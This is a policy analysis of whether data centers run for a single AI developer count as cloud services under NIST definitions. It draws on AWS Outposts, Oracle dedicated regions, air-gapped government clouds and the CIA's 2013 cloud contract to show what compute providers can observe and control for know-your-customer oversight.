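# Dedicated cloud regions, on-premises cloud and sovereign cloud as precedents for single-customer AI computing

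## What makes computing a cloud service when there is only one customer

Cloud computing means renting out computing power, storage and software over a network. Usually, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google spreads many customers' work across the very large number of machines it runs. These companies also run cloud equipment for single customers, sometimes a few racks in the customer's building and sometimes whole sites. AI developers now contract for entire data centers on terms that look similar.

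A company that builds a data center, fills it with AI chips and runs it for a single AI developer, which uses every machine, could be a cloud provider with one customer, a landlord, or a contractor that looks after equipment on the AI developer's behalf. Real deals vary in these ways. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, reported that the investors Macquarie and GIC would own and fund new US data centers for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and that Anthropic would pay rent. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* (2026) described early talks in which Anthropic would lease up to a gigawatt of capacity directly from a data center developer, as part of an effort to rely less on cloud providers. Anthropic therefore seems to see a difference between being a data center developer's tenant and being a cloud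 provider's customer.

No two contracts for AI data centers look quite the same, according to The Information's *Desperation to Get Data Centers Online Is Reshaping Companies' Bargaining Power* (2026): one company may secure the land and power, another build and operate the site, a third lend the money and a fourth use the machines. Cost drives much of this variety. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts a one-gigawatt AI campus at about $41 billion and describes a shift towards financing in which the users of the computing do not own the assets.

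The label "cloud service" matters because proposals for overseeing AI place duties on the companies that supply computing. The best known of these duties is customer verification, also called know-your-customer (KYC), which requires a provider to establish who its customer is. Banks developed the practice, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed extending it to computing providers, for customers whose use passes a set amount of computation. Providers would keep records and report any customer that fits a government's high-risk profile. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gave providers four roles: helping to secure AI models against theft, keeping records of use, verifying what customers do, and restricting access for those that break the rules.

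Part of the case for these duties depends on providers having many customers. Heim and colleagues argue that regulating through providers saves effort because each one typically serves several AI firms and can pick out the few customers whose usage is large enough to matter. Neither advantage applies to a company with one customer. Confirming that customer's identity also takes little work when it has signed for a whole data center. It is less certain what the customer does with the machines and whom it lets use them, but the operator may still have usage records and be able to cut off access.

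### The working parts of a cloud

A cloud region is a group of data centers that offers a provider's services as one unit, largely independent of the provider's other regions. A tenant is a customer whose work runs on the provider's machines. In an ordinary region, many tenants share the hardware, and software keeps them apart. A machine, rack, building or region is single-tenant if it serves only one customer.

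The control plane is the software that creates, changes, meters and deletes computing resources. It is separate from the customer's own work, which runs on those resources. When a customer orders a hundred servers through a web page, the control plane checks the account, finds free machines, starts them and starts billing. The *Cloud Computing Reference Architecture* (2011), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a similar layer, called the "resource abstraction and control layer", whose software allocates resources, controls access and monitors usage. The physical layer below it includes the computers, networks, power supply and air conditioning.

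The same document lists what a cloud provider does: it acquires and manages the computing infrastructure, runs the cloud software, and arranges delivery to customers over a network. This list helps to classify a company that supplies an AI developer's data center. If the company supplies only a building with power and cooling, it covers just the bottom of the physical layer, and "landlord" fits it well. If it also maintains the servers but the developer runs its own control plane on them, it is closer to a contractor. Only a company that operates the control plane does the whole job NIST describes.

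Provider and customer each control part of a cloud system, so they share the work of protecting it. The shared responsibility model is the written division of that work. When a customer rents basic infrastructure, such as virtual machines (software imitations of a computer, several of which can run on one physical server), NIST makes the customer fully responsible for the operating systems inside those virtual machines. The provider controls the physical server's operating system. With finished applications, such as web-based email, the provider does most of the work. Isolating one tenant's work from another's is less of a concern when one organization has the cloud to itself.

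### The NIST definition

The standard definition of cloud computing comes from Mell and Grance (2011), in *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, which NIST published after 15 drafts. It describes on-demand network access to "a shared pool of configurable computing resources" that customers can obtain and release quickly, with little effort on the provider's side. A cloud has five essential characteristics:

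- On-demand self-service: a customer can obtain server time or storage automatically, without dealing with a person at the provider.
- Broad network access: the services are available over a network, through standard mechanisms that work with many kinds of device.
- Resource pooling: the provider's resources serve "multiple consumers using a multi-tenant model", and the provider assigns and reassigns them as demand shifts.
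- Rapid elasticity: customers can expand and shrink their use quickly, so that supply often appears unlimited to them.
- Measured service: the system meters usage, and both provider and customer can see the figures.

Mell and Grance then distinguish four deployment models. A public cloud is open to the general public. A community cloud is reserved for organizations with shared concerns, such as common security requirements. A private cloud is reserved for a single organization. A hybrid cloud connects two or more of these so that data and applications can move between them, but each remains a distinct cloud.

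A private cloud may be "owned, managed, and operated by the organization, a third party, or some combination", and it may be on or off the organization's premises. A remote data center that another company owns and runs for one customer therefore qualifies if it has the five characteristics. NIST's companion documents call this an outsourced private cloud.

Ownership mattered more in NIST's earlier definition of cloud computing than in the final one. The earlier wording, reproduced in a draft of NIST's *Cloud Computing Synopsis and Recommendations*, said that a third party could manage a private cloud but did not mention third-party ownership. It described the public cloud as owned by "an organization selling cloud services". The final definition dropped that clause and stated that a third party may own a private cloud. Public, community and private clouds are now distinguished by their intended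 audience, as Microsoft's *An Inconvenient Truth of the NIST Definition of Cloud Computing, SP 800-145* points out.

None of this is a legal test. Mell and Grance meant the definition for broad comparisons, and said they did not intend it to constrain how anyone deploys or sells computing. They did not design it for use in legislation.

### One customer and a shared pool

Two parts of the definition appear to conflict. Every cloud must pool its resources for multiple consumers, yet a private cloud serves one organization.

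The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing describes the single organization that uses a private cloud as "comprising multiple consumers (e.g., business units)", so the consumers who share the pool can be departments of one firm. A bank's trading desk and its payroll office, for example, could draw on the same machines, each using capacity the other has released.

*Evaluation of Cloud Computing Services Based on NIST SP 800-145* (Simmon, 2018), a later NIST report, adds that a service meets the pooling requirement if it can serve multiple tenants, however many it actually serves. An "essential" characteristic is one the provider must be able to supply, though the customer may choose not to use it. On this view, a provider that installs its standard multi-tenant software in a building for one customer is running a cloud, even if a second tenant never arrives. Pooling is internal to the system,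 so the customer has to rely on the provider to confirm it.

This formally settles the matter, but the test is awkward. Simmon also says that in a private cloud only one organization can use the service and the resources beneath it. The software must therefore be able to serve other tenants, while a contract or a configuration excludes them. A test of unused capability would also be a strange way for a regulator to decide who owes a duty. Almost any operator with standard cloud software would pass, while one whose software suits a single AI developer might fail, even though the two sites could be doing the same work.

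The more substantial problem is elasticity, which pooling makes possible. *Cloud Computing Synopsis and Recommendations* (Badger, Grance and colleagues, 2012) points out that a private cloud has a fixed capacity at any given time, whether at the customer's site or a provider's. It can offer its users elasticity only if it is large enough and their workloads are diverse enough. Otherwise it has the same capacity limits as a traditional data center.

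An AI developer with many teams, some training models and others serving them to the public, might well meet that condition. A developer that uses the whole site for one long training run would not, because it has nobody to release machines to and little use for self-service. Calling such a site a cloud seems a stretch, whatever its software could do.

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute provider" because they associate "cloud" more with a business model than with supplying computing power. Their term covers companies that use their computing mainly in-house, and they argue that a large technology company should not escape its duties by calling its use internal. Egan and Heim had been more tentative, writing that it "could be desirable" for such companies to monitor their own use and keep records, but that the question needed more research. Under the wider term, the number of customers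 no longer determines whether a duty exists, but it still affects what the duty can achieve, since a company that verifies itself provides no independent check.

Counting customers is also difficult because a cloud's customer may itself be a cloud, as Badger and colleagues note. An AI developer that fills a data center and sells access to its models has its own users, so the site has one tenant by contract but serves many people through that tenant. Heim and colleagues treat the developer as the final customer, because their definition of a compute provider excludes services that offer only ready-made models. That is reasonable for their purposes, but it means that a provider that verifies its tenant learns nothing about the people who use the tenant's models.

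### Five questions inside the word "dedicated"

If the definition of cloud does not settle what a single-customer provider is, it helps to ask what "dedicated" means. The word combines five questions that can have different answers.

The servers and the building can have different owners, and the servers usually cost more. Van Nieuwerburgh attributes about two-thirds of the roughly $8.2 billion cost of a 200-megawatt AI training campus to computing equipment and one-third to real estate and power infrastructure. Whoever owns the servers bears the loss if the chips become obsolete.

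Holding the site means controlling its doors and power, which a company can do under a lease. Badger and colleagues analyze this control in terms of a security perimeter, a barrier that outsiders can cross only on enforced terms. A customer with a private cloud on its own premises can draw one perimeter around everything. An outsourced private cloud has two perimeters, the customer's and the provider's, and security depends on both and on the link between them.

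Most of the duties that Heim and colleagues propose depend on who operates the control plane. That operator can suspend a single account directly and has records of how much computation a job used. A landlord could only cut the electricity to the whole building, and could at best guess a job's computation from the power meter.

A cloud service can be exclusive to one customer to different degrees. A provider might reserve a building for that customer, or only promise to keep the customer's work separate on equipment that others share. Badger and colleagues warn that an outsourced private cloud essentially becomes a public cloud if it relies only on the mechanisms that normally separate customers in a public cloud.

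The NIST definition does not address which country's law applies to the operator. Simmon lists freedom from the legal requirements of multiple jurisdictions among the benefits of a private cloud, but that is possible only where the operator and the customer are subject to the same country's law. Even then, foreign law may apply to the equipment. A US rule in force since November 19, 2026 requires a license to export or transfer certain AI chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that they are for a data center providing significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule gives data center operators reason to review their checks on customers.

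An ordinary public region and a company's own server room give simple answers to all five.

| Question | Ordinary public region | Company's own server room |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the hardware? | The provider | The company |
| Who holds the site? | The provider | The company |
| Who operates the control plane? | The provider | The company, if there is a control plane |
| Who else may use the machines? | Any customer the provider accepts | Nobody outside the company |
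| Whose law reaches the operator? | That of the provider's home country and of the region's location | That of the company's own country, if the room is there too |

The provider owns or runs almost everything in the public region, and the company owns and runs everything in the server room, so people can say "cloud" or "in-house" and be understood. But neither label requires every part of that arrangement. Large cloud companies increasingly use leases and joint ventures, as Van Nieuwerburgh describes, and a provider that rents its building is still a cloud provider. The server room can also become a private cloud without an outside provider. If the company's technical staff install software that lets departments help themselves to pooled and metered machines, it can meet the NIST definition even though the company doesn't sell computing to anyone.

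Whether something is a cloud therefore depends much more on the control plane than on ownership or location. Dedicated products divide these features between the provider and the customer. When a provider places its own racks in a customer's server room and runs them remotely, the provider supplies the hardware and the control plane, while the customer supplies the site and has exclusive use of the machines.

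## Dedicated regions and provider-run racks on the customer's site

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers racks of this kind under the name Outposts. AWS owns the servers and switches, installs them in a building the customer manages, and runs them as part of one of its ordinary cloud regions. Typical users include factories and hospitals that need computing close to their equipment, and organizations that must keep data in a country where AWS has no region. AWS (2021) asked system architects to imagine a few racks unplugged from an AWS data center, rolled into the customer's building and reconnected with a very long cable.

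Oracle goes further with Dedicated Region, installing a complete cloud region in the customer's data center. This includes the control plane, which for Outposts stays in AWS's own data centers. The control plane's location affects what the provider learns about the customer's work and how much the customer could keep doing after cutting the provider off.

### How an Outposts rack works

To order an Outposts rack on AWS's website, the customer first states how much weight the site's floor can bear, how much power is available and what kind of fiber the building has. A first-generation rack is 203 centimeters high and needs a loading dock, elevators that can carry it, and a room kept between 5 and 35 degrees Celsius. The largest power configuration supplies about 13 kilowatts. A 200-megawatt AI campus draws as much power as about 15,000 of these racks, so Outposts is a precedent for the division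 of control but not for scale.

When ordering, the customer also chooses a parent region, the AWS region that will manage the rack. On the agreed date, an AWS team brings in and positions the rack, and the customer's electrician connects the power. The AWS team then links the rack to AWS over the customer's network and sets up its capacity. The installation is complete when the customer confirms that the capacity appears in its AWS account. The customer's engineers can then create virtual machines on the rack with the same tools they would use in a public region.

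The rack maintains an encrypted connection, called the service link, to its parent AWS region over the internet or a private line. An engineer who wants a new virtual machine on a rack in the same building still sends the request to the control plane in that region, which sends instructions to the rack over the service link. The link also carries any traffic between the customer's machines on the rack and its machines in the region.

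If the link fails, running virtual machines stay up and people in the building can still use them over the local network. But nobody can launch, start, stop or terminate a machine until the connection returns, according to AWS's FAQ. Storage volumes keep working, though the rack cannot restore their backups if a drive fails during the outage. The rack stores its measurements and logs for up to seven days and sends them once the link is back. If the outage lasts longer, AWS may never receive some of them. AWS tells customers that it did not design Outposts for places with little or no connectivity.

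This matters for oversight because the service link runs through the customer's own network, so the customer can cut it. AWS would notice, and its systems would automatically notify the account that owns the rack, but AWS could not stop the work already running there and might lose part of the usage record after a week. While the link was down, the customer could not replace a failed virtual machine or start an additional one. That might be tolerable for a short job, but it would probably become a serious handicap for a long training run across many machines, some of which will fail.

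### Returning the rack and dividing the security work

When a rack goes back to AWS, its drives still contain the customer's data. Outposts encrypts everything it stores, and the drives are readable only with the Nitro Security Key, a small removable device that AWS attaches to the front of every compute or storage unit. Turning a screw on the device crushes the chip inside, so nobody can decrypt the data left on the drives.

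The order of steps for returning a rack protects both the customer and AWS. The customer first shuts down its virtual machines, makes backups, deletes its storage volumes and submits a request to end the service. It must leave the rack switched on until an AWS retrieval team arrives and powers it down. Either the customer or the team then destroys the keys, so a customer that doesn't trust AWS with its old data can destroy them itself before the equipment leaves the building.

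The same device creates a new risk, because anyone who can reach the front of the rack can make the customer's data permanently unreadable. AWS therefore advises customers to control access to the room with measures such as keys and biometrics.

In a public region, AWS guards the building, supplies backup power and maintains several network connections. With Outposts, the customer does all of this. The customer must also decide how much spare capacity to buy for growth and server failures, because the rack's capacity is fixed. AWS remains responsible for the equipment inside the rack, the software that runs the virtual machines, and the cloud services on top. The 2021 guide places the boundary at a fiber patch panel, where the customer's cables meet AWS's.

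The boundary is less clear in some models. Some second-generation racks contain special network cards for customers such as financial exchanges, which have to manage the cards and the associated switches themselves. Customers control who enters the room, but they have no right to open the equipment. AWS forbids them to alter or reverse-engineer it and may fit it with tamper monitoring.

### What AWS can observe

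AWS knows which account ordered the rack and where the rack stands. Because the control plane runs in an AWS region, AWS also receives each request to create or delete a machine. Its CloudTrail service logs who made each request, when, and from which IP address. Customers use these logs to audit their own staff, but AWS could hold the same information.

The rack also continuously sends back other data, including the health of each virtual machine, metering records, and the share of each machine type's capacity that each account is using, with readings as often as every five minutes. Because the capacity of each machine type is known, someone with these figures could work out the maximum amount of computation an account could have done. The actual amount would be harder to establish, since a customer can occupy a machine without keeping it busy.

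AWS also receives labels that customers write, such as machine tags and storage folder names. A careless name could reveal what a project is about.

Outposts uses the Nitro System, the same underlying technology as AWS's public regions. AWS states that it designed Nitro so that nobody, including its own employees, can get into a customer's workload without the customer's authorization. This is AWS's description of its own product, but it fits the division of labor, since AWS can run the rack from the outside without reading what is in the virtual machines. An AWS employee could see that an account had used a hundred machines for a month, but would have to infer whether those machines had trained a language model or simulated the weather.

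Content can still leave the site, depending on the customer's choices. Backup copies of storage volumes, for example, go to the parent region by default, so a customer that wants to keep them on site has to arrange local storage.

### Oracle's control plane inside the building

Oracle has used the name Cloud@Customer for several products, and their control planes are not all in the same place. Exadata Cloud@Customer, a database system, resembles Outposts in this respect. A control plane server at the customer's site must connect over the internet to a region of Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI), Oracle's public cloud. The customer can route that connection through a simple proxy server, but Oracle does not support inspecting the traffic. Compute Cloud@Customer offers a small set of basic services and starts at one rack. An Oracle executive told BigDATAwire (2022) that it suited a few dozen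 workloads, whereas a customer could run its entire IT operation on a dedicated region.

Oracle launched Dedicated Region Cloud@Customer in July 2020, with Nomura Research Institute in Japan and Oman's Information and Communications Technology Group among the first customers (Oracle, 2020). The whole system, including the control plane that handles requests for virtual machines, is on the customer's premises, and Oracle manages it remotely, according to StorageReview.

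Oracle's *OCI Dedicated Region FAQ* adds that each dedicated region is in a separate "realm" from Oracle's public regions. The realms are not connected, and the customer manages its region through its own console. Oracle also keeps the addresses of the console and services off the public internet.

Setting up a region is similar to setting up an Outposts rack, but on a larger scale. According to Oracle's *Dedicated Cloud Build Readiness*, the customer supplies the building, floor space, power, cooling and access for telecommunications companies. Oracle delivers the racks and installs them in a caged area called the Oracle secure area. It then operates the region around the clock, installs updates and repairs faulty hardware, though its technicians must arrange a visit to make repairs. The customer guards the building and must confirm that it has measures such as cameras, visitor logs and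 intrusion detection. Oracle's staff handle data destruction inside the secure area, so the customer is less directly involved in that step than with an Outposts rack.

A dedicated region should cope better with a lost connection than Outposts does. Since the control plane is local, the customer's engineers should still be able to start and stop machines. But they would lose the help of Oracle's remote staff, who watch for faults and install updates, so problems would build up over time.

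Oracle lets the customer run its own firewall and block other traffic, but requires it to let Oracle's management traffic through unaltered. When Oracle changes the list of permitted addresses, the customer has 72 hours to apply the change, according to Oracle's architecture documentation. Because the customer controls the firewall, it could break these rules, shut Oracle out and still have a working cloud, at least for a while, whereas with Outposts it would keep only the jobs that were already running.

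A regulator that wanted a provider to be able to suspend an AI developer's access would therefore need to ask where the control plane is as well as who runs it. AWS and Oracle both operate the control planes of these products, but AWS does so on machines in its own buildings and can refuse a customer's next request whatever the customer does, while Oracle depends on a connection that passes through the customer's equipment.

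### From a large installation to three racks

Dedicated regions were at first a product for very large organizations, because a full set of cloud services needs many machines before it can do any work for the customer. Oracle has since reduced the minimum to three racks with a version called Dedicated Region25. Data Center Dynamics reported that its initial footprint was 75 percent smaller than that of Oracle's other dedicated regions, which implies a previous minimum of about 12 racks. Oracle (2025) announced in October that customers could buy this version, which it had previewed earlier. Oracle's *Dedicated Region* gives an upper limit of 450 racks.

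Oracle calls three racks in one room a "region", though the word usually refers to a group of data centers. It justifies the name by saying that the racks offer the same services as a public region, more than 200, and don't need another region to function. They are less robust than a public region, however. Oracle aims for the reliability of a single availability domain, the part of a public region that roughly corresponds to one data center. A customer that wants protection against a flood or an earthquake needs a second site, which Oracle recommends placing at least 50 to 100 miles away.

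As in any private cloud, capacity is limited to the machines already installed. Oracle sizes the first installation to the customer's first-year forecast, monitors usage, and adds racks as demand grows. Customers pay for what they consume, as in a public region.

### What Oracle can observe

To charge this way, Oracle has to meter the services. It knows who the customer is, how much of each service the customer uses and how close the region is to full. It also monitors the hardware at all hours. A provider required to keep usage records would therefore have roughly the same information as it would in a public cloud.

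Much of the more detailed data can stay on the customer's site. Oracle advertises that customers can run large language models in its dedicated region and keep tight control over data flows and metadata, meaning information about the work. An Outposts rack, by contrast, routinely sends machine identifiers and labels to its parent region.

Oracle's employees nonetheless log in to the region to run it, under limits described in Oracle's *Dedicated Region Security*. Staff must use approved devices and prove their identity with a hardware token. They enter through a bastion, a gateway server that admits them for a limited time and only to the machines the task requires. Oracle keeps audit logs and separates its management network from the networks that carry the customer's work. These measures mostly limit people, while encryption adds a technical limit whose strength against Oracle itself depends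 on who controls the keys.

Oracle can also act on individual users. A dedicated region can have one tenancy or several, such as one for each department. Oracle's *Dedicated Region Overview* advises customers to choose when they sign the contract because they cannot convert the region later. In a region with several tenancies, the customer's administrators can file an urgent ticket asking Oracle to remove a suspicious user or stop suspicious activity, and can identify the user, the machine and the session. Oracle therefore has the practical means to restrict access inside a region built for one customer, though in this procedure it acts at the customer's request rather than against the customer.

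### A dedicated region with customers of its own

Some organizations want a dedicated region to serve their own customers. Fujitsu, the Japanese technology company, plans to use Oracle's Dedicated Region25 in its own data centers to run applications and services for its customers, who don't need to know that the machines are Oracle's. An AI developer that sells access to a model is in much the same position.

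Oracle Alloy goes further by letting the buyer, which Oracle calls an operator, resell OCI services under its own brand. The operator sets prices, account types and support levels, and sends the bills, as Oracle explained when it introduced the product. Oracle deals directly with the operator, which deals directly with the end customers.

Oracle's contract for such a region may name one customer, but the region is not dedicated or single-tenant in any sense that matters to its users. If the operator sells to the general public, the site is a public cloud under the NIST definition.

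Under a customer verification rule, Oracle could check the operator and still learn nothing about who was using the machines. The operator opens the users' accounts and collects their money, so it is much better placed to verify them, and a sensible rule would treat the operator as the provider.

The technical duties are harder to assign, because descriptions of who runs an Alloy region differ. Leo Leung, an Oracle vice president, told Channel Futures that partners run and staff their own data centers and call on Oracle only when significant problems arise. That would suit countries where only citizens may work in such facilities. According to Oracle's build guide, which covers both Alloy and Dedicated Region, Oracle operates the cloud platform in each. Oracle's overview of Alloy falls between these accounts, with Oracle providing the platform, software updates and "operational support".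 The arrangement may vary between operators, so a regulator could not tell from the product's name which company holds the usage logs.

| Question | AWS Outposts | Oracle Dedicated Region | Oracle Alloy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the hardware? | AWS | Oracle | Oracle supplies it; ownership depends on the contract |
| Who holds the site? | The customer | The customer, with a caged area for Oracle's equipment | The operator |
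| Who operates the control plane? | AWS, from its own region | Oracle, remotely, on machines in the customer's building | The operator manages accounts and prices; the split of technical work varies |
| Who else may use the machines? | Other accounts in the customer's organization | Other departments, if the region has several tenancies | Any customer the operator accepts |

Alloy operators can also sell dedicated regions. In what Oracle calls a Reserved Region, the operator sets aside a whole region for one end customer and hides it from all its other customers. Oracle's only customer in this arrangement is the operator, and Oracle has no direct dealings with the end customer.

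So whether the provider has only one customer depends on which company is treated as the provider, and on whether customers are counted across the company or at the site. A single-customer exemption would be easy to exploit if it applied site by site, because a large cloud company could put each big client in its own region. If it applied to the company as a whole, it would exempt a firm set up to run one data center but not an Alloy operator with an identical site. In both cases, the exemption would depend little on what happens on the machines.

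### An air-gapped installation run by the customer's own staff

Military and intelligence agencies, among others, want clouds with no outside connection. Outposts cannot serve them because a rack cut off from its parent region soon becomes unmanageable. An air-gapped cloud must contain its own control plane, as a dedicated region already does.

Oracle runs Isolated Cloud Regions for national security customers and lists an isolated version of Compute Cloud@Customer among its products. In July 2026 it was the front-runner to build an air-gapped cloud for Japan, which the United States was pressing to do more against Chinese hacking, according to *Oracle leads race to build Japan an air-gapped cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). Google sells its on-premises system, Google Distributed Cloud, in connected and air-gapped versions. Microsoft, whose on-premises product is Azure Local, released tools in October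 2026 that give customers more control over encryption keys and cloud operations and support disconnected environments, according to *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow* (Singal, 2026).

A provider can still run an air-gapped system by stationing its own employees inside. They can create accounts, read the meters and watch what administrators do, much as they would elsewhere. But they have to work in the building, under closer supervision by the customer, and any report to the provider's headquarters or to a regulator has to leave by a route the customer permits.

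When the customer's own staff take over operations, they decide who gets an account and keep the metering data. The provider knows which organization it sold to and what equipment it delivered, and it learns about the health of the hardware when the customer asks for a repair. It does not see administrator actions and cannot suspend anyone. It could refuse to supply spare parts or software updates, but a site with a good stock of parts might run for months before that had much effect.

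Such an installation can still be a private cloud, but the customer is the cloud provider. The company that built the system is now an equipment supplier, even if it still owns the racks and calls the product a cloud service. If the operator had to verify the customer's identity, the customer would be checking itself, while giving that duty to the supplier would amount to a check at the time of sale.

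That check would have some use for AI. A supplier that knows how many chips it delivered, and of what type, can calculate the most computation the site could perform in a month, which may be enough to tell whether a large training run is possible there. To find out whether one took place, the supplier would need the usage logs. A contract could require the customer to hand these over periodically, but the supplier would be relying on files that the customer's staff had produced.

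## Regions reserved for governments

A government agency can hire a company to run an isolated cloud for it. In 2013 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) hired Amazon to build a copy of Amazon's public cloud inside government buildings and operate it for the intelligence agencies alone. Amazon had already opened GovCloud, a region for government work, in 2011. Any US public body or contractor that meets GovCloud's entry conditions can apply to use it, whereas the CIA's cloud served only agencies the government chose.

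### GovCloud and its entry check

AWS built GovCloud because US rules limit who may see certain data. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US arms export rules, cover technical information about weapons as well as the weapons. Agencies had to keep such data where only "US persons", meaning citizens and permanent residents, could reach it. According to AWS (2011), this had kept them from putting the data in the cloud. GovCloud restricts both physical and network access to US persons.

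AWS opened a second GovCloud region in 2018 and offered it to federal, state and local agencies, their IT contractors, and other customers with regulated workloads. In NIST's terms this is a community cloud, reserved for organizations with shared concerns. The region has many tenants, so AWS is clearly a cloud provider there.

GovCloud also verifies its customers. All Things Distributed's *Expanding the Cloud* (2018) explains that AWS admits only vetted US entities. The holder of a customer's root account, which has full control over the customer's resources, must also confirm that they are a US citizen or permanent resident. This establishes who the customer is, as a KYC rule for AI would. AWS has a commercial reason to be careful, because agencies would avoid a region that anyone could enter. A provider has less reason to be strict when the check is meant to protect the public from the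 customer.

### What the CIA asked for

In June 2012 the CIA invited bids for a single contract to supply cloud services to the US intelligence agencies. The winner would have 270 days to get the system working. The CIA could then place orders for four years, with options to extend by three years and then by two more. The maximum value was $600 million before any extension.

The award led to a legal dispute, and the two resulting decisions describe the project similarly. In *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), the Government Accountability Office, which hears protests from companies that lose federal contracts, wrote that the provider would install and operate "a copy of its existing public cloud (modified where necessary)" on government premises. In *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States* (2013), Judge Thomas Wheeler called the project a "custom clone" of the provider's public cloud.

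The copy was to include the services and sales model as well as the machines. Bidders had to offer a catalog of services at fixed prices. The provider and the agencies would divide responsibility for the system much as a provider and its customers do in an ordinary public cloud. The cloud also had to add and remove machines automatically as an application's needs changed, even for applications the agencies supplied themselves.

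The CIA planned to accept only commercial cloud providers that already ran a large public service. AT&T and Microsoft protested the qualification requirements, and the CIA removed the wording they had challenged. It still examined the public cloud each bidder would copy. IBM lost marks because its final proposal cast doubt on whether its public cloud could automatically scale customers' own applications. The evaluators accepted that the cloud IBM was offering the agencies would have this feature, but they wanted to see it in its existing public cloud.

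The CIA took its cloud provider's business with other customers as evidence that the single-customer version would work. An AI campus that Amazon or Microsoft runs for one developer could fit this model if the provider installs its standard cloud there. A company whose only site serves one developer fits the model poorly because it has no public cloud to copy.

Both decisions treat the project as cloud computing without examining the question. GAO started from the usual description of a cloud as a shared and scalable pool, then considered a system in government buildings that only intelligence agencies would use. This is consistent with NIST's view that the consumers sharing a pool can be parts of one organization. Amazon's own executives had been stricter, arguing that "private clouds" were not authentic cloud services, according to *CIA faulted for choosing Amazon over IBM on cloud contract*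 (2013). The companies were fighting over prices and contract terms, so neither decision rules on what makes a company a cloud provider.

### Amazon's award and IBM's protest

Amazon won the contract in February 2013 although its price was higher. The bids compared as follows.

| | Amazon | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Price the company proposed | $149.06 million | $64.8 million |
| Price after the CIA's adjustments | $148.06 million | $93.9 million |
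| Guaranteed minimum payment | $25 million | $39 million |
| CIA's rating of the technical demonstration | Very good | Marginal |
| CIA's rating of overall risk | Low | High |

These prices covered the initial setup and six sample types of order, which helps explain why they are far below the $600 million ceiling. The CIA decided that Amazon's technical advantages were worth the extra $54 million over five years.

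A provider that builds inside a government facility cannot rent idle machines to other customers, as a public cloud provider can. The CIA therefore let bidders set a guaranteed minimum payment for the first year of service, so that they could recover part of their infrastructure spending. IBM's minimum was about twice what the CIA expected to spend with it that year. IBM also wanted to be able to renegotiate the whole agreement if later spending did not exceed the minimum. The CIA counted both terms as risks. A company that fills a data center with chips for one AI developer has the same reason to want guaranteed payments, and much more money at stake.

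IBM protested 12 days after the award. Its main complaint concerned a sample order for analyzing 100 terabytes of data on large groups of machines. The CIA had told bidders to assume the machines would be busy all the time. IBM first priced a full year of continuous processing, as the other bidders did, but its final proposal priced a single 36-hour run. The CIA scaled that price up to 243 runs, enough to fill a year.

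GAO decided in June 2013 that the CIA had not compared the bids on a common basis, because the CIA did not know how many runs Amazon's price covered. GAO also objected that the CIA had relaxed a clause on computer viruses for Amazon alone after selecting it. GAO recommended that the CIA reopen the competition.

The CIA agreed to do so, and Amazon sued in the US Court of Federal Claims. Judge Wheeler ruled for Amazon in October 2013, finding that IBM had no chance of winning the contract and so neither supposed error had harmed it. He also found that IBM had raised its objections too late and had deliberately changed its price to create grounds for a protest. IBM strongly disputed this. CIO's *Judge hits IBM in CIA cloud case* reported that IBM was not expected to appeal, which cleared the way for Amazon to build the cloud.

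### More users and more providers

Amazon says its first Top Secret region opened in 2014 and was the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. The company added a Secret region in 2017 and later opened a second region at each level.

The group of users has since widened. In mid-2026 AWS gave cleared defense contractors and other eligible organizations access to Secret-West, a Secret-level region where they can build and test software for national security work (Mitchell, 2026, *AWS launches Secret-West cloud for defence contractors*). AWS also announced up to $1 billion in cloud credits for intelligence agencies (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*). Private companies with the required security clearance can therefore use a classified cloud, and AWS can add customers without changing how it runs the machines.

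The CIA also stopped relying on one provider. In November 2020 it awarded the successor contract, Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E), to Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle. Washington Technology's *CIA makes awards for intelligence community's next massive cloud contract* (2020) reported that the five would compete for individual orders from 17 intelligence agencies over 15 years. Procurement documents had valued the contract at "tens of billions" of dollars, but the CIA never gave an exact ceiling.

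Using several providers gives the customer more bargaining power, but then no provider sees all of the customer's computing. This would be a problem for a rule requiring providers to report customers whose use passes a set amount of computation. A developer could stay below the threshold at each of five companies while exceeding it in total, and a regulator would notice only by combining the companies' records.

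Government regions are also approaching the size of AI campuses. In late 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers, with construction starting in 2026. That is about $38 billion per gigawatt, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $41 billion for a one-gigawatt AI campus. Amazon plans to divide the capacity among its GovCloud, Secret and Top Secret regions. Agencies will be able to train and customize models there and use existing ones such as Anthropic's Claude.

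The plan is therefore a much closer precedent than an Outposts rack for the scale of AI campuses. It is a weaker precedent for single-customer computing, because AWS will sell the capacity to many agencies. Amazon says it already supports more than 11,000 government agencies.

### Screening the staff and the software

Besides restricting which customers can use a region, governments set rules for the provider's staff who maintain it, based on nationality, background checks or both. US citizens on US soil operate GovCloud. For its most sensitive unclassified data, the Defense Department requires anyone with access to be a US citizen, US national or permanent resident. A security clearance is an additional test, in which the government investigates the individual.

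Software is harder to screen. An air-gapped region cannot download updates, so somebody has to carry in each new version, for example on a storage device, and approved staff have to check and install it. The people who wrote the software may be anywhere in the world, even if those staff are all cleared US citizens.

The virus clause in the CIA contract shows how hard it is for a provider to vouch for other people's code. It originally required the contractor to certify that it would undertake to keep all the software it supplied free of viruses. Amazon negotiated a version that covered only software it had developed and provided itself. GAO pointed out that this was a substantial exception, because Amazon planned to supply products from other developers, including the MySQL database and Red Hat's version of Linux. The CIA argued that the contract's other security requirements still protected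 it against malicious code, and Wheeler agreed that the clause was redundant.

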